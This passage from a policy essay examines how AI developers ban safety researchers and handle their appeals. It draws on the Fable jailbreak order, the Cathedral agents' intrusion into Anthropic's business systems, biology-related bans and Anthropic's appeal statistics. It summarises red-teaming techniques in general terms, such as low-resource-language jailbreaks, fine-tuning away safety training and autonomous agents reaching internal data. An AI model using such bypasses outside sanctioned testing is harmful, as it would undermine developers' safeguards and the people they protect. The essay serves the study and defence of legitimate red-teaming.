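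Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, put public pressure on the government by organizing an open letter, which argued that other AI models had the same ability and that the order had taken the best tools away from defenders. Nearly 150 security leaders signed it, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*. The article also reports that the administration began casting a security researcher, whom Anthropic had brought in to assess the reported jailbreak, as a "radical Democrat". That label did not address the researcher's assessment, but such attacks are easier to make when one side has chosen the reviewer.

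Legion LegalTech, a California customer with developers in Canada, sued on June 23 to have the order set aside. The government lifted the controls a week later, and Fable returned on July 1. Negotiation probably mattered more than the lawsuit. Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, reports that in exchange for the lifting of the controls, Anthropic agreed to look for security problems itself, work on standards for later models and tell the government about malicious use.

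Anthropic also trained a new classifier. The company says it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flags more harmless requests during routine coding. A researcher who had started testing Fable on June 10 got it back after nineteen days with different safeguards. She might have had to start her tests again, and she had no say in the terms.

The withdrawal suggests adding to the definition that a user has to know who made the decision, or she may appeal to someone who can't change it. Under *The Santa Clara Principles*, companies should tell users when a state actor was involved, and Anthropic did so on the day of the order. A less formal request could be harder to trace. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that OpenAI was also asked to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. To decide whom to challenge, a researcher outside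 that group would need to know whether the limit was OpenAI's choice.

### Whether researchers have a stronger claim

Every customer would benefit from clear reasons and a fair appeal. Researchers can argue that they also need a reviewer whom the developer doesn't control, because outsiders find flaws that developers miss and a developer benefits when those findings aren't made public. If nobody can review a developer's bans, it can choose who gets to criticize it, so it shouldn't have the only say over whether a researcher keeps her access.

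Banning a researcher differs from banning other customers because other people would have learned from her work. This argument doesn't depend on her suffering more than other customers, and a small business built on a model could lose far more from a ban. The *Mathews* test has no obvious way to account for the loss to those other people, because it weighs a private interest against the government's, and here part of the public interest is on the researcher's side.

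There is good evidence that outsiders find flaws after release. Longpre and colleagues list studies that bypassed safeguards by using languages with little training data, and others that removed a model's safety training through the developer's customization service. More recently, Anthropic, two governments and several private organizations spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before its release, yet within three days of the release the government was acting on a bypass that Amazon's researchers had found.

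Anthropic considered that bypass minor, and Amazon, a major investor in the company, is not a typical independent researcher. But Anthropic changed its safeguards in response and launched a program for outside researchers to submit more jailbreaks, so it evidently expects them to find some. These examples don't show how often outsiders report something the developer already knew, so it is harder to say how much they add overall.

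Developers benefit only partly from silence. They have good reason to want to hear about flaws, and several pay for reports, but they may not want everyone else to hear about them. The Fable order made that concern more serious, because Anthropic lost its two newest models for almost three weeks over a single reported jailbreak. Stamos and others worried that companies would respond by removing abilities that defenders rely on. Companies might also become less tolerant of outsiders who look for jailbreaks. Anthropic's new program suggests the opposite, though it also means that Anthropic hears about the jailbreaks first.

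The evidence shows that developers can choose their critics, but not that they regularly do. Midjourney's treatment of Southen looks suspicious but has other possible explanations. Developers can also keep testers out without banning anyone. In September 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had not given the UK's AI Security Institute access to Mythos 5.1 before its release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* adds that British officials worried about a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. That is a different complaint from retaliation, but even a government institute depended on the developer's consent for access.

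The power to deny access matters even if no developer abuses it. When a model has few published flaws, a reader can't tell whether it is safe or whether the people who would have found the flaws lost their accounts. That doubt hurts honest developers too, so they also have a reason to accept outside review.

When a company says that a researcher broke its rules, its denial of access is open to challenge because a reviewer can check that factual claim. Companies may generally choose their customers, and nobody has a general right to a Claude account. Developers could object on these grounds, and the objection is much stronger if the company gives no reason and simply doesn't want the researcher as a customer, because the reviewer then has no claim to check.

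Only a limit on the grounds for denying access would help in that case, and that is a bigger demand to make of a company. Longpre and colleagues propose that companies promise not to limit research on the grounds that it may be against the company's interests. Such a promise is easiest to justify for the largest developers, whose models affect many people who never agreed to the terms. *The Santa Clara Principles* similarly set their most detailed expectations for the largest or most mature companies.

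Researchers have a weaker case for access when they could answer their question with an open-weight model. Anthropic found that Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model, could identify the same software vulnerabilities that Fable had identified in Amazon's tests. Someone who wanted to know whether AI can find such vulnerabilities could have used Kimi without anyone's permission. But Amazon's researchers also found a way around Fable's safeguards, which they could not have discovered by testing Kimi.

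A more practical worry is that giving reasons helps attackers evade detection. If a company tells an attacker which of a hundred prompts triggered the ban, the attacker can avoid that wording next time. *The Santa Clara Principles* accept that companies may withhold notice in some cases, such as spam, phishing and malware, provided they say so in their rules. In other cases, a company can name the rule and the conversation without revealing how its classifier works. This still reveals something, but so can a warning without reasons. After OpenAI's o1 warnings, one user was soon guessing in public which words had triggered them. An outside reviewer could also examine the sensitive details in confidence, although the researcher would then be in the same position as someone fighting classified evidence.

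Attackers will certainly pose as researchers, and every false claim will take up a reviewer's time. This is the hardest objection to answer, but the account can stay suspended during the review, and the reviewer can ask for evidence that is hard to invent afterward, such as a dated protocol or a history of reporting flaws. Established academics will find this evidence easier to provide than newcomers will, so some honest people will fail the check.

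Reviewers should demand more proof when wrongly restoring an account could do more harm. Restoring the account of someone who copies film stills does limited damage, but restoring the account of someone collecting instructions for a nerve agent could be disastrous. In the second case, a reviewer could reasonably let the work continue only under supervision, or not at all. Still, refusing to review any bans would be a poor way to deal with impostors. Longpre and colleagues warn that honest researchers then avoid studying the weaknesses that attackers continue to exploit.

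## Which research is in good faith, and who decides

Most proposals to protect testers cover only good-faith research, so someone has to decide which research qualifies. Longpre and colleagues start from a definition that the US Justice Department adopted in 2022, when it told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the federal anti-hacking law. HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties for other organizations, uses nearly the same words. The definition requires a researcher to meet all of its conditions on her purpose, her method and her use of the results.

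### Purpose, harm and use

The researcher may enter a computer "solely" for "good-faith testing, investigation, and/or correction" of flaws in its security. This is partly circular, because it uses "good-faith" to define good faith. The word "solely" is more informative, because it limits the purpose of the access, not the person's reasons for taking the job. A bounty hunter who enters a system to find a flaw and does nothing else there meets the condition, even if she only wants the money, but she fails it if she also copies the customer list.

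She must also work "in a manner designed to avoid any harm to individuals or the public". Because of the word "designed", this depends on how she planned the work, whether or not anyone was hurt, so a careful test that goes wrong can still qualify. The condition doesn't mention harm to the company that owns the computer, so an embarrassing paper wouldn't count against her, although Anthropic's consumer terms forbid conduct that exposes the company to reputational harm. Crashing a chatbot's servers probably would count against her, since the people who rely on it are members of the public.

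Finally, she must use what she learns "primarily to promote security or safety". "Primarily" is looser than "solely", so she can also use it to advance her career or sell her services. Under HackerOne's longer wording, the research can benefit the whole class of devices or services that she tested, or their users. Someone who tests Claude to warn users of all chatbots would therefore qualify even if Anthropic gained nothing. But a company often closes an account mid-test, before the researcher has used the results, and a reviewer can then judge only what she planned to do with them.

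### From security flaws to unwanted behavior

The Justice Department had security flaws in mind, such as a bug that lets a stranger read other people's email. A chatbot that explains how to make a weapon may have no such bug, and the person who asked it hasn't broken into anything. Longpre and colleagues therefore extend the definition to what they call safety research, which elicits "any unwanted behavior" that the company's usage policy normally disallows.

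The extension makes the definition fit red-teaming but leaves its boundary less certain, because people may disagree about which behavior is unwanted, while they can usually agree on whether a stranger got into a system. A reviewer can consult the usage policy, but companies write it to control customers, not to list everything worth studying, so it may not mention, for example, a chatbot's habit of flattering its users. Longpre and colleagues present forbidden behavior as one thing their definition includes, so a study of flattery could still qualify, but the researcher would have to argue the point.

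The condition about harm also changes when researchers test a model for dangerous knowledge. The main danger in a security test is usually that the tester exposes someone's data, but here the model's answer can itself be dangerous, so the researcher has to consider where she stores it and who can read it.

HackerOne's AI Research Safe Harbor, a statement that companies can adopt to promise not to sue, covers "probing model behavior, unintended outputs, safety bypasses, or robustness issues". That list doesn't depend on a company's usage policy, so research on flattery fits more easily. HackerOne keeps the statement separate from its older one for security research. Its chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, explained in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the Justice Department's language helped security researchers, but "it doesn't necessarily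 apply to all AI research".

Adopting HackerOne's statement doesn't change which products a company lets outsiders test, so a company could display the badge while its bounty program excluded the model. Anthropic's bounty rules of May 2026 show how narrow a program can be. They cover the company's infrastructure and code but exclude jailbreaks and harmful outputs. Anthropic asks anyone who finds a jailbreak to email it to a different address.

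### What a researcher could offer as evidence

A reviewer could judge good faith by who the researcher is, what she intended, how she worked or what resulted from the work. The Justice Department's definition doesn't include the researcher's identity, but companies rely on identity when they decide whom to trust.

Credentials such as a university post, earlier papers or a record of rewarded bug reports are easy to check, but they don't rule out bad conduct. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a criminal who stole companies' data and extorted them, and who claimed to have collected legitimate HackerOne bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the victims. If the claim is true, anyone who checked only the payments would have taken this person for an experienced bounty hunter.

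A researcher could show her intention with a dated protocol, a grant proposal or an email sent to the company before the test, but an attacker can prepare such documents too. Honest people can also be wrong about what their work is for. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program, where most of the thousands of staff thought they were doing basic or defensive research. A reviewer would have learned very little about the program from a sincere statement by one of them.

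Evidence about method is usually stronger, because the company can compare its own logs with the researcher's to check whether she used only her own accounts and stopped once she had demonstrated the flaw. Under its bounty rules, Anthropic judges good faith largely by method. Testers must not exploit a flaw further than necessary to prove it, must not keep data, and must report any data they come across by accident. Such restraint is hard to fake, since an attacker who stops early gives up whatever the attack was for. It is weaker evidence when a single answer from a model would be enough to do damage.

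The last kind of evidence is what the researcher did after the test. She can show that she reported the flaw, published a paper or deleted dangerous outputs. Someone whose test found nothing has less to show, but that isn't a sign of bad faith, since a failed attempt to break a safeguard is also a finding. Overall, a reviewer should probably give most weight to method, use documents about intention to interpret the logs, and treat identity as supporting evidence.

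### The Cathedral dispute

In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral announced that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's business systems in under twelve hours. Four former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency had founded the company a few months earlier. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents got in through third-party sales, HR and IT software, not through Claude. They reached salary details, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

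Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had accessed a limited set of systems, but said Cathedral hadn't reached customer conversations, source code or model weights. It accused Cathedral of overstating the implications for national security and of not disclosing all its testing. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* that Anthropic also accused Cathedral of breaking its bug-bounty rules. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to the absolute minimum, following best practices for security research.

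Accounts of how the test unfolded also differ somewhat. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) relays Anthropic's claim that Cathedral spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software, gave up, and turned to the business software. Anthropic said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it shut off Cathedral's access the same day.

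Chowdhary writes that Cathedral ran the test under Anthropic's authorized disclosure program. Anthropic (2026) had closed its separate disclosure program in May and moved it into the bounty, so the bounty rules presumably applied. Under those rules, testers should avoid "accessing, acquiring, or using the content of any communications" on Anthropic's systems, unless the access is inadvertent.

Both companies could be telling the truth. Cathedral may have opened only what it thought necessary to prove how serious the problem was, and that may still have been more than Anthropic allows. A person or an agent must have read at least part of the Slack messages to know they were about advanced models. Even if the agents did this without instructions, as Cathedral might say, someone who sends an autonomous agent into another company's systems should be responsible for what it opens, at least where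 they could have blocked it in advance.

Under the Justice Department's definition, Cathedral's commercial motive isn't a problem. Investors value the company at $1.4 billion and it gained publicity from the test, but it could still have entered the systems only to find flaws. Its claim to good faith is weakest on harm to individuals, because employees have an interest in keeping their pay and messages private. Exaggerating a finding is bad practice, but the work is still security research. Hiding tests would be more serious, since Anthropic can't look for damage from a test it doesn't know about. The two companies' logs could settle most of these questions.

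Even if Cathedral broke a bounty rule, it may not have acted in bad faith, because people also break rules through carelessness or because they read them differently. But Anthropic's promise not to sue depends on both a good-faith effort and compliance with the rules, so an honest tester could lose that protection through one careless step.

### The scientists whom Anthropic blocked

In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which working scientists had used Claude for research on viruses or toxins that could also have helped someone develop a biological weapon. In May, it had banned accounts in several of these cases. Anthropic wrote that it didn't assert that the scientists intended harm. One wanted help with a grant application for research, to be done at a military institute, that could make a virus more dangerous. Another was building a collection of venom compounds with the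 stated aim of developing painkillers and other drugs. "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised," Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Volz in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*.

These scientists were using Claude as a tool, not testing it, so definitions of good-faith AI research don't cover them. But Anthropic would have the same trouble judging a researcher who tested whether Claude gives dangerous help with biology.

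Anthropic considered the military affiliation and the users' efforts to hide. Some routed their traffic through servers in the United States, and one told Claude to keep the descriptions in progress reports vague. Concealment is weak evidence, though, because a scientist in a country that Anthropic doesn't serve has to hide her location to use Claude at all, whatever she is working on. Affiliation isn't decisive either. In 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, Anthropic found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

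In the two cases involving venoms and toxins, the formal reason for the bans was that the users had broken Anthropic's regional rules. A company can check a user's location much more easily than her purpose, and banning her for her location avoids accusing her of anything worse. But her good faith then plays no part in the decision, so a safety researcher in an unsupported country couldn't rebut the charge even with an excellent protocol and perfect logs.

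The bans also had uneven effects. The operator of a platform that supplied Claude to some of the virologists was back within days under new identities, whereas an honest researcher who obeys a ban loses her access for good.

### Copied images, early publication and anonymous testers

Whether Reid Southen's tests of Midjourney count as good-faith research depends on the wording of the definition. A model that reproduces film stills has no security flaw in the usual sense, so the Justice Department's version probably excludes his work. The extension by Longpre and colleagues includes it if the usage policy forbids such images, and HackerOne's phrase "unintended outputs" probably covers it too. It is less clear whether preventing copyright infringement counts as promoting safety. Midjourney could also have argued that Southen, as an artist, had a personal interest in exposing infringement, but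 his published results also served as a warning to Midjourney's customers. The copies did little harm, since nobody would watch a few stills instead of the film, though selling them as posters would have done more.

The definition doesn't specify whether a researcher must wait for a fix before she publishes. Under Anthropic's bounty rules, she may not reveal even the existence of a flaw to anyone else until she has "received written confirmation" from the company. Anthropic promises to acknowledge a report within three business days but sets no deadline for that confirmation. Security researchers often wait a fixed period instead. Tech Brew's *Mythos was built behind closed doors. Now everyone’s on notice* describes a 90-day norm and mentions that Google published a flaw in 2015 before Microsoft had released its patch.

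A fixed period suits AI models less well, because a company may have no complete fix for a jailbreak after 90 days or even a year. If researchers always had to wait for a fix, the public might never hear about some flaws. A researcher can often reduce the danger by publishing what she found but withholding the prompts that would let others repeat it. Publishing working prompts for something dangerous on the day of discovery is much harder to reconcile with a duty to avoid harm. It might be justified if attackers were already using the flaw and people needed the details to protect themselves.

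A tester can meet every condition in the definition without giving her name. She may want to stay anonymous because she fears retaliation from the developer or trouble with her employer. Anthropic's rules require bounty hunters to use an email address from HackerOne and to label their requests with their HackerOne username, which lets Anthropic identify test traffic. The company promises not to disclose a tester's name without her consent unless the law requires it. Its rules also exclude people on sanctions lists and residents of countries under US sanctions.

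A tester who leaves no label gives the company less reason to trust her. In one of the biology cases, Anthropic listed a privacy-focused email provider and an automatically generated username among the signs of concealment, but a cautious safety researcher might use both. She could leave her name and protocol with a university or nonprofit, which would confirm after a ban that she had registered the test beforehand. The company would have to trust that organization, but it wouldn't have to know who she was.

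### Who could decide

The company can decide fastest, and it has the logs. Anthropic's bounty rules give it "final and sole discretion" over whether a tester is acting in good faith. The rules also include a presumption in favor of testers who follow them, so testers at least know what to do. But in the Cathedral dispute, those rules make Anthropic the final judge of the startup's good faith, even though the startup had just entered Anthropic's own systems.

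University ethics boards mostly protect the human participants in studies, so a test that involves only a model may be outside their remit. A board that reviewed the plan in advance could provide good evidence of what the researcher intended. But it wouldn't normally see what the researcher did afterward, and people like Southen, who work outside universities, may have no board to ask.

A bounty platform knows the customs of security testing and already deals with both sides, but companies are its customers, so a researcher might reasonably doubt its neutrality. An independent panel could include experts suited to each case, such as a virologist for a test about viruses. It would need access to the company's logs, a promise from the company to accept its decisions, and funding that didn't depend on whom it favored. A court could compel both sides to produce evidence, and its ruling would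 bind them. But it would be slow, and it might decide a case only on whether the researcher broke the contract, without considering whether she acted in good faith.

HackerOne says a company should not decide alone whether a particular action was in good faith. The company and the researcher should try to agree, and if they can't, they should look to best practices and standards. This is better than letting one side define the standard, but HackerOne doesn't say who decides if they also disagree about best practices. Cathedral has said that it followed best practices, and Anthropic still objects. Anthropic runs its bounty on HackerOne's platform, so companies that host programs there evidently don't have to give up sole discretion.

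HackerOne also says that a company may not withdraw protection retroactively. Otherwise a researcher could rely on a promise, report an embarrassing flaw and then learn that the promise no longer applied to her. HackerOne makes an exception for clear evidence of bad faith, on the grounds that the protection never applied in such a case. That makes sense for someone who lied about her purpose, but a company could use the same reasoning to withdraw protection from anyone it had come to distrust, unless somebody else decided whether the evidence was clear. Anthropic's rules address part of the problem, because a flaw reported before a policy change stays under the old version. But Anthropic can still change its mind about whether the researcher acted in good faith.

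HackerOne wrote both principles for security research. There is a stronger objection to applying them to dangerous AI capabilities, because the company has to answer for the consequences if an outside panel wrongly clears someone. Anthropic's explanation of the biology bans is similar. Volz reports that the company couldn't tell whether the research was legitimate and erred on the side of caution because missing malicious activity could have severe consequences.

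The objection justifies letting the company be cautious, but not letting it decide alone. The public would suffer most from a biological attack, but it also loses when a company wrongly bans someone who would have found a flaw. A company has much more to lose from enabling an attack than from a wrongful ban, because nobody can blame it for a flaw that was never found. If it weighs only its own risk, it will ban too many people.

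The parties could reduce the conflict by deciding separately whether a past test was in good faith and whether the researcher should get her access back. A panel could judge good faith from the logs and documents, with little danger to anyone. In the most dangerous fields, the company could keep the final say on access. A researcher found to have acted in good faith might still be unable to test the model, but the company would have to clear her name and drop any threat to sue.

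## How appeals work inside AI companies

A researcher who loses her account usually has to appeal first to the company that closed it. OpenAI and Anthropic describe their appeals processes on public help pages, and Anthropic also publishes how many appeals it receives and how many succeed.

### From the notice to the form

At OpenAI, an appeal normally starts from the email that announces the ban. OpenAI says on its help page that this email gives the reason and contains an appeal link. Someone who can't open the email can use a separate form, and someone who never received it has to contact support. Each decision has its own link, so a user who gets two notices at once has to choose the right link.

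OpenAI promises less in *Transparency & content moderation* (2026), where it says only that it "may notify you with details and reasons" after it acts against an account. A notice that a user copied into *My OpenAI account is deactivated and help.openai.com does not work* (2025) fits this wording. It mentioned activity "that is not permitted under our policies" but didn't identify the rule or the conduct. The user had just tried to verify their identity on a page that crashed, and concluded that the ban must be a system error because they hadn't submitted anything. log4j, the researcher with the Samsung television, at least learned that his category was "cyber abuse".

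OpenAI asks users who appeal a ban for their account and organization numbers, and for any relevant information on why the ban was a mistake. It also asks when somebody else may have had access to the account. It doesn't mention research, but a tester could attach her protocol as relevant information. She should include it in her first appeal, because she may not get a second.

On its help page, Anthropic tells banned users to appeal by logging in to claude.ai with the closed account and filling out a form that they can't reach any other way. It lists possible grounds for a ban (repeated violations of the usage policy, sign-up from an unsupported location and breaches of the terms) but doesn't promise to tell users which applied to them.

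Anthropic accepts challenges to warnings by email. For API customers, it bases warnings on "ongoing thresholds of violative behavior" across the whole account. If a lab shares one account, a red-teamer whose script sends thousands of forbidden prompts could therefore trigger a warning for all her colleagues. When Anthropic pauses an entire organization's access, a member whose own account is in good standing can click a button to request a review.

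Google also takes appeals through a form, at least for Antigravity, its programming tool. In *Antigravity ban*, a post on Google's developer forum, Leonardo_Lopez shared an error message that cited a violation of the terms of service and invited an appeal, but didn't specify the violation. Someone on the forum then quoted a clause against using third-party software to reach the service, which may or may not have been the reason. Lopez had been trying to use Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 through Antigravity, so a safety researcher in his position would have had to appeal to Google while studying Anthropic's model.

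### Who reviews the appeal, and by when

Anthropic's Safeguards team handles appeals. The same team designs and runs the monitoring that leads to bans, according to the company's Transparency Hub. Anthropic doesn't promise to give an appeal to an employee who had no part in the ban, though it may well do so. Even then, the reviewer would be judging the work of close colleagues, and perhaps the accuracy of a classifier that the team built.

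OpenAI doesn't say who reviews appeals. It says that it "may reassess" a decision after an appeal, in light of anything new the user provides. That wording doesn't commit OpenAI to reassessing the decision or to having a person read the appeal. OpenAI also warns that it may act against people who misuse the complaints process, for example by submitting "manifestly unfounded notices". An honest researcher should be safe from that, but she may hesitate to send a third or fourth appeal.

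Anthropic sets no deadline for appeals. Its help page apologizes for slow replies, which it attributes to a recent launch and a rise in email. OpenAI does have a target, but it appears on a page for British users, *The UK Online Safety Act* (2026). The company aims to finish reviewing reports, appeals and complaints within 10 business days, or longer in complex cases, and a red-teamer's case is likely to be complex. OpenAI adds that it will follow up only if it needs more information or has some to share, so on a literal reading a user might hear nothing even after the review ends.

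A Google user reported in *Appeal for lifting AG ToS ban* (2026) that they had been told to expect their account back within 24 to 72 hours of appealing, and were still waiting after more than 90 hours.

European users get somewhat better terms from OpenAI. Under its *Europe Terms of Use*, the company must be "acting reasonably and objectively" when it decides that a user broke the rules or could cause harm. That gives a researcher a standard to cite in her appeal. OpenAI also promises reasonable efforts to warn users before it terminates an account, so that they can export their data. But it makes exceptions where a warning would be inappropriate or where it reasonably believes continued access would cause damage.

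### Transcripts and prepaid credit

Anthropic's terms allow it to delete a user's material after ending her access, but according to its help page, all banned users can request a data export without contacting the company. Anthropic may restrict what they can export, depending on the violation. A spammer might get everything, while someone accused of seeking weapons information might not. Anthropic has an obvious reason to withhold dangerous answers, but a biosecurity red-teamer needs those answers as her experimental results, and she needs the surrounding prompts to defend herself. She should keep her own copies from the start.

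OpenAI's page on account closures doesn't offer a data export. 新浪网 reported in *突然大规模封号，ChatGPT回应* (2026) that some users banned in a November 2026 wave complained that they could no longer open their chat histories.

Researchers who test through the API may also have prepaid credit in the account. Under OpenAI's *Service Credit Terms*, this credit is not refundable except where the law requires it, and normally expires a year after purchase. In a forum post titled *OpenAI deactivated my account after I added $5,780 in credits*, one user said that the automated replies only explained how to sign up again with a different email address.

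In *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, a discussion on the forum Hacker News, a customer said Anthropic had suspended their firm's Claude Team plan, but the firm's separate API account kept working and was billed for renewal. The administrators couldn't check the charges because Anthropic had banned their email addresses.

### How the procedures score

The table compares these procedures with the parts of a challenge set out earlier. The scores are for what each company promises.

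| Part of a challenge | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| A rule the user could know | Partly; "unsolicited safety testing" is undefined | Mostly; jailbreaks need prior authorization |
| Notice of the restriction | Mostly, by email | Mostly, at login |
| Specific reasons | Partly; its pages differ | No promise |
| A chance to answer | Yes | Yes |
| A reviewer who can reverse the ban | Yes | Yes |
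| An independent reviewer | No | No |
| A deadline | A target on the UK page | No |
| A full remedy | Partly; access returns | Partly; access returns, and exports may be limited |

Both companies make it fairly easy to submit an appeal but promise little about how they will decide it. Neither offers to show the user the conversations it flagged. *The Santa Clara Principles* call for a new reviewer and an explanation of the result, but neither company commits to these on its help pages.

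These gaps hurt a red-teamer more than most users. Someone whose account was hijacked can explain that without knowing which prompts the company objected to. A red-teamer probably sent the prompts herself and has to explain why, which is hard to do without knowing which ones are at issue, since she may have sent several thousand.

### OpenAI's mistaken suspensions in June 2026

On June 5, 2026, some users lost access to their OpenAI accounts. OpenAI wrote on its status page that an issue had caused accounts to be "incorrectly suspended" and that it was restoring them. Pulsetic, a service that tracks outages, logged the incident as lasting 2 hours and 42 minutes in *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026). OpenAI emailed the users whose accounts it had restored, but it did not publish the number of accounts affected or the cause.

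The correction was much faster for those users than an appeal, and they didn't have to argue for it, because OpenAI had found an error in its own system and could reverse every suspension it traced to that error. Users it had missed, or who believed it had missed them, fared worse.

In *Account Suspension Appeal*, a computer science student wrote that OpenAI had banned them during the same period and had not replied to days of emailed appeals. In *Account Deactivated*, rvarella complained that OpenAI was rejecting appeals without explanation, even though a bug had closed accounts the week before. A reply confirmed the bug and suggested filing a support ticket.

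Appealing quickly may not have helped. In the discussion *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, a user demanded that OpenAI restore the accounts that were still closed. Someone replied that the frustration was understandable, especially if OpenAI had processed the user's appeal before the broader fix, and that an account still suspended probably needed an individual review. If OpenAI rejected some appeals before it found the bug, those users may have needed a second review to get their accounts back.

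It's impossible to tell from these posts whether the bug closed the writers' accounts. OpenAI presumably also banned people for good reasons that day, and those people would have had an incentive to blame the bug.

Users reported another wave of bans on June 25, but OpenAI admitted only to wrongly canceling some subscriptions. IsDown's *Small Number of Users Have Incorrectly Cancelled Subscription* (2026) records that incident, which lasted about ten hours, and doesn't mention mistaken bans. *Paid ChatGPT Plus User Caught in June 25 False-Positive Ban Wave* (2026) describes an appeal filed on June 26 and rejected on July 1. In *Pro 20x Account Deactivated Due to Potential Guardrail False Positives*, a user suspected that the bans were connected to a fault OpenAI had acknowledged in its abuse and fraud detection. One person in that discussion got an account back. The timing makes a connection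 plausible, but OpenAI hasn't confirmed one.

### What users report about rejections

Users' complaints about both companies are strikingly similar. They are one-sided, and people who got their accounts back after a day have little reason to post, so the complaints can't show how often appeals go badly. They are still useful as examples of what a bad appeal looks like.

A developer in Kazakhstan described an appeal to OpenAI in *API Organization Deactivated Without Prior Warning*. OpenAI closed the developer's account on March 30, 2026, with a notice that didn't specify a violation. The developer appealed and answered questions from an AI support agent. OpenAI rejected the appeal in under 24 hours with a generic message and refused to consider another. If this description is accurate, the developer never learned what to rebut.

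凤凰网's *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026) collects similar complaints about Anthropic. One developer wrote on the code-sharing site GitHub that Anthropic had disabled a paid account on October 3 and rejected the appeal with a general reference to its usage policy. After a further appeal, Anthropic replied that the decision was final. Others found only the message "Your account will remain closed" on the page where the appeal form had been.

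*ChatGPT deactivates accounts without warning, even Pro* (2026) reports that during OpenAI's November bans, some users said the company had rejected their appeals within minutes. That speed suggests a machine made the decision, although a person could also skim and reject a short appeal in that time. Nobody could read a research protocol and compare it with the logs that quickly. The article also reports that one banned user belonged to OpenAI's access program for cybersecurity specialists. If so, passing OpenAI's checks did not prevent the ban.

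OpenAI's support account responded to the wave of bans by saying it couldn't handle appeals in a public forum, and directed people to the link in their email or the official form. It didn't explain the bans. 新浪网 reported that most of the banned accounts had suspicious features, such as shared payment cards, bulk registration or resold API access. Some users said they had followed the rules but lost their accounts because the system had linked them to banned ones.

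A false positive can also have a fairly mundane cause. *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive* describes a user who had used ChatGPT to summarize job candidates' employment histories, and who offered to send OpenAI the job postings and hiring records. A reviewer could check that explanation in a few minutes. A red-teamer's explanation takes longer to check, because the reviewer has to decide whether a real attempt to get around a safeguard was legitimate.

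### What Anthropic's figures show

For July to December 2025, Anthropic (2026) reported 1.45 million banned accounts, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 bans reversed on appeal. In July 2026, Anthropic updated the page with far higher figures for the first half of that year. The table also includes figures for two earlier periods, which Anthropic published in February 2025 (Anthropic, 2025) and August 2025. The percentages are calculated from Anthropic's rounded numbers.

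| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Appeals per ban | Reversals per appeal | Reversals per ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jul–Dec 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| Jan–Jun 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| Jul–Dec 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| Jan–Jun 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% | 0.37% |

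The percentages are approximate for another reason too. Anthropic may decide a December appeal in January, and some people appeal more than once.

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's bans rose almost eightfold over the previous half-year. Appeals rose about as much, but reversals rose about 25-fold, so the overturn rate, the share of appeals that succeed, roughly tripled. Anthropic's reviewers may have become more willing to admit mistakes, or its detection systems may have made more of them. A single faulty filter that closed thousands of accounts could also have caused the increase. Anthropic doesn't explain the change, and a researcher's chances on appeal would depend on which explanation is right.

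About nine in ten appeals to Anthropic fail, but that doesn't mean appealing is almost for show, as 凤凰网 concluded. If most people who appeal did break the rules, a fair reviewer should reject most appeals. The article also assumed that the people who appeal are mostly developers and other heavy users. They might be, but a fraudster with a paid account has a reason to appeal too.

The volume of appeals makes careful review difficult. Anthropic received about 2,200 appeals a day in the first half of 2026. Spending ten minutes on each would take about 46 people working eight hours a day, seven days a week, and spending half an hour would take nearly 140. Anthropic could afford either, but it has a strong incentive to automate the easy cases, and a researcher's appeal can look like an easy case if the reviewer sees only a long list of jailbreaks.

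OpenAI publishes less than Anthropic about bans and appeals. The campaign site No AI Lockout lists official disclosures in *Public Data. Public Sources*, but the list includes no comparable table from OpenAI. Both companies also report under the European Union's Digital Services Act, a law on how online services moderate content. OpenAI says the law requires it to cover user complaints, among other subjects. But Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only services within the scope of the law, so it can't replace a worldwide count.

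### Why the overturn rate is not the error rate

It is tempting to infer from the 2025 figures that Anthropic wrongly banned 0.12% of accounts, or 3.3%. The published numbers support neither conclusion.

Suppose that 1% of the 1.45 million bans in late 2025, or 14,500, were mistakes. Even if all 1,700 reversals corrected real mistakes, Anthropic would have fixed only about 12% of them. The other 12,800 people would still be banned, and the table wouldn't show their bans as errors because they either didn't appeal or lost their appeals.

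More generally, let *e* be the share of bans that are mistakes, *a* the share of wrongly banned users who appeal, and *r* the share of those appeals that succeed. If Anthropic reverses only mistaken bans, then

*e* × *a* × *r* = 0.12%

Anthropic publishes enough to calculate the share of bans overturned on appeal, but not the share of bans that were mistaken, how many wrongly banned users appeal, or how often those appeals succeed. If every wrongly banned user appealed and won, the error rate would be 0.12%. If half of them appealed and a quarter of those won, it would be about 0.9%. If only 5% appealed and a tenth of those won, it would be about 23%, or 340,000 accounts. The last case is extreme, but the figures in the table don't rule it out.

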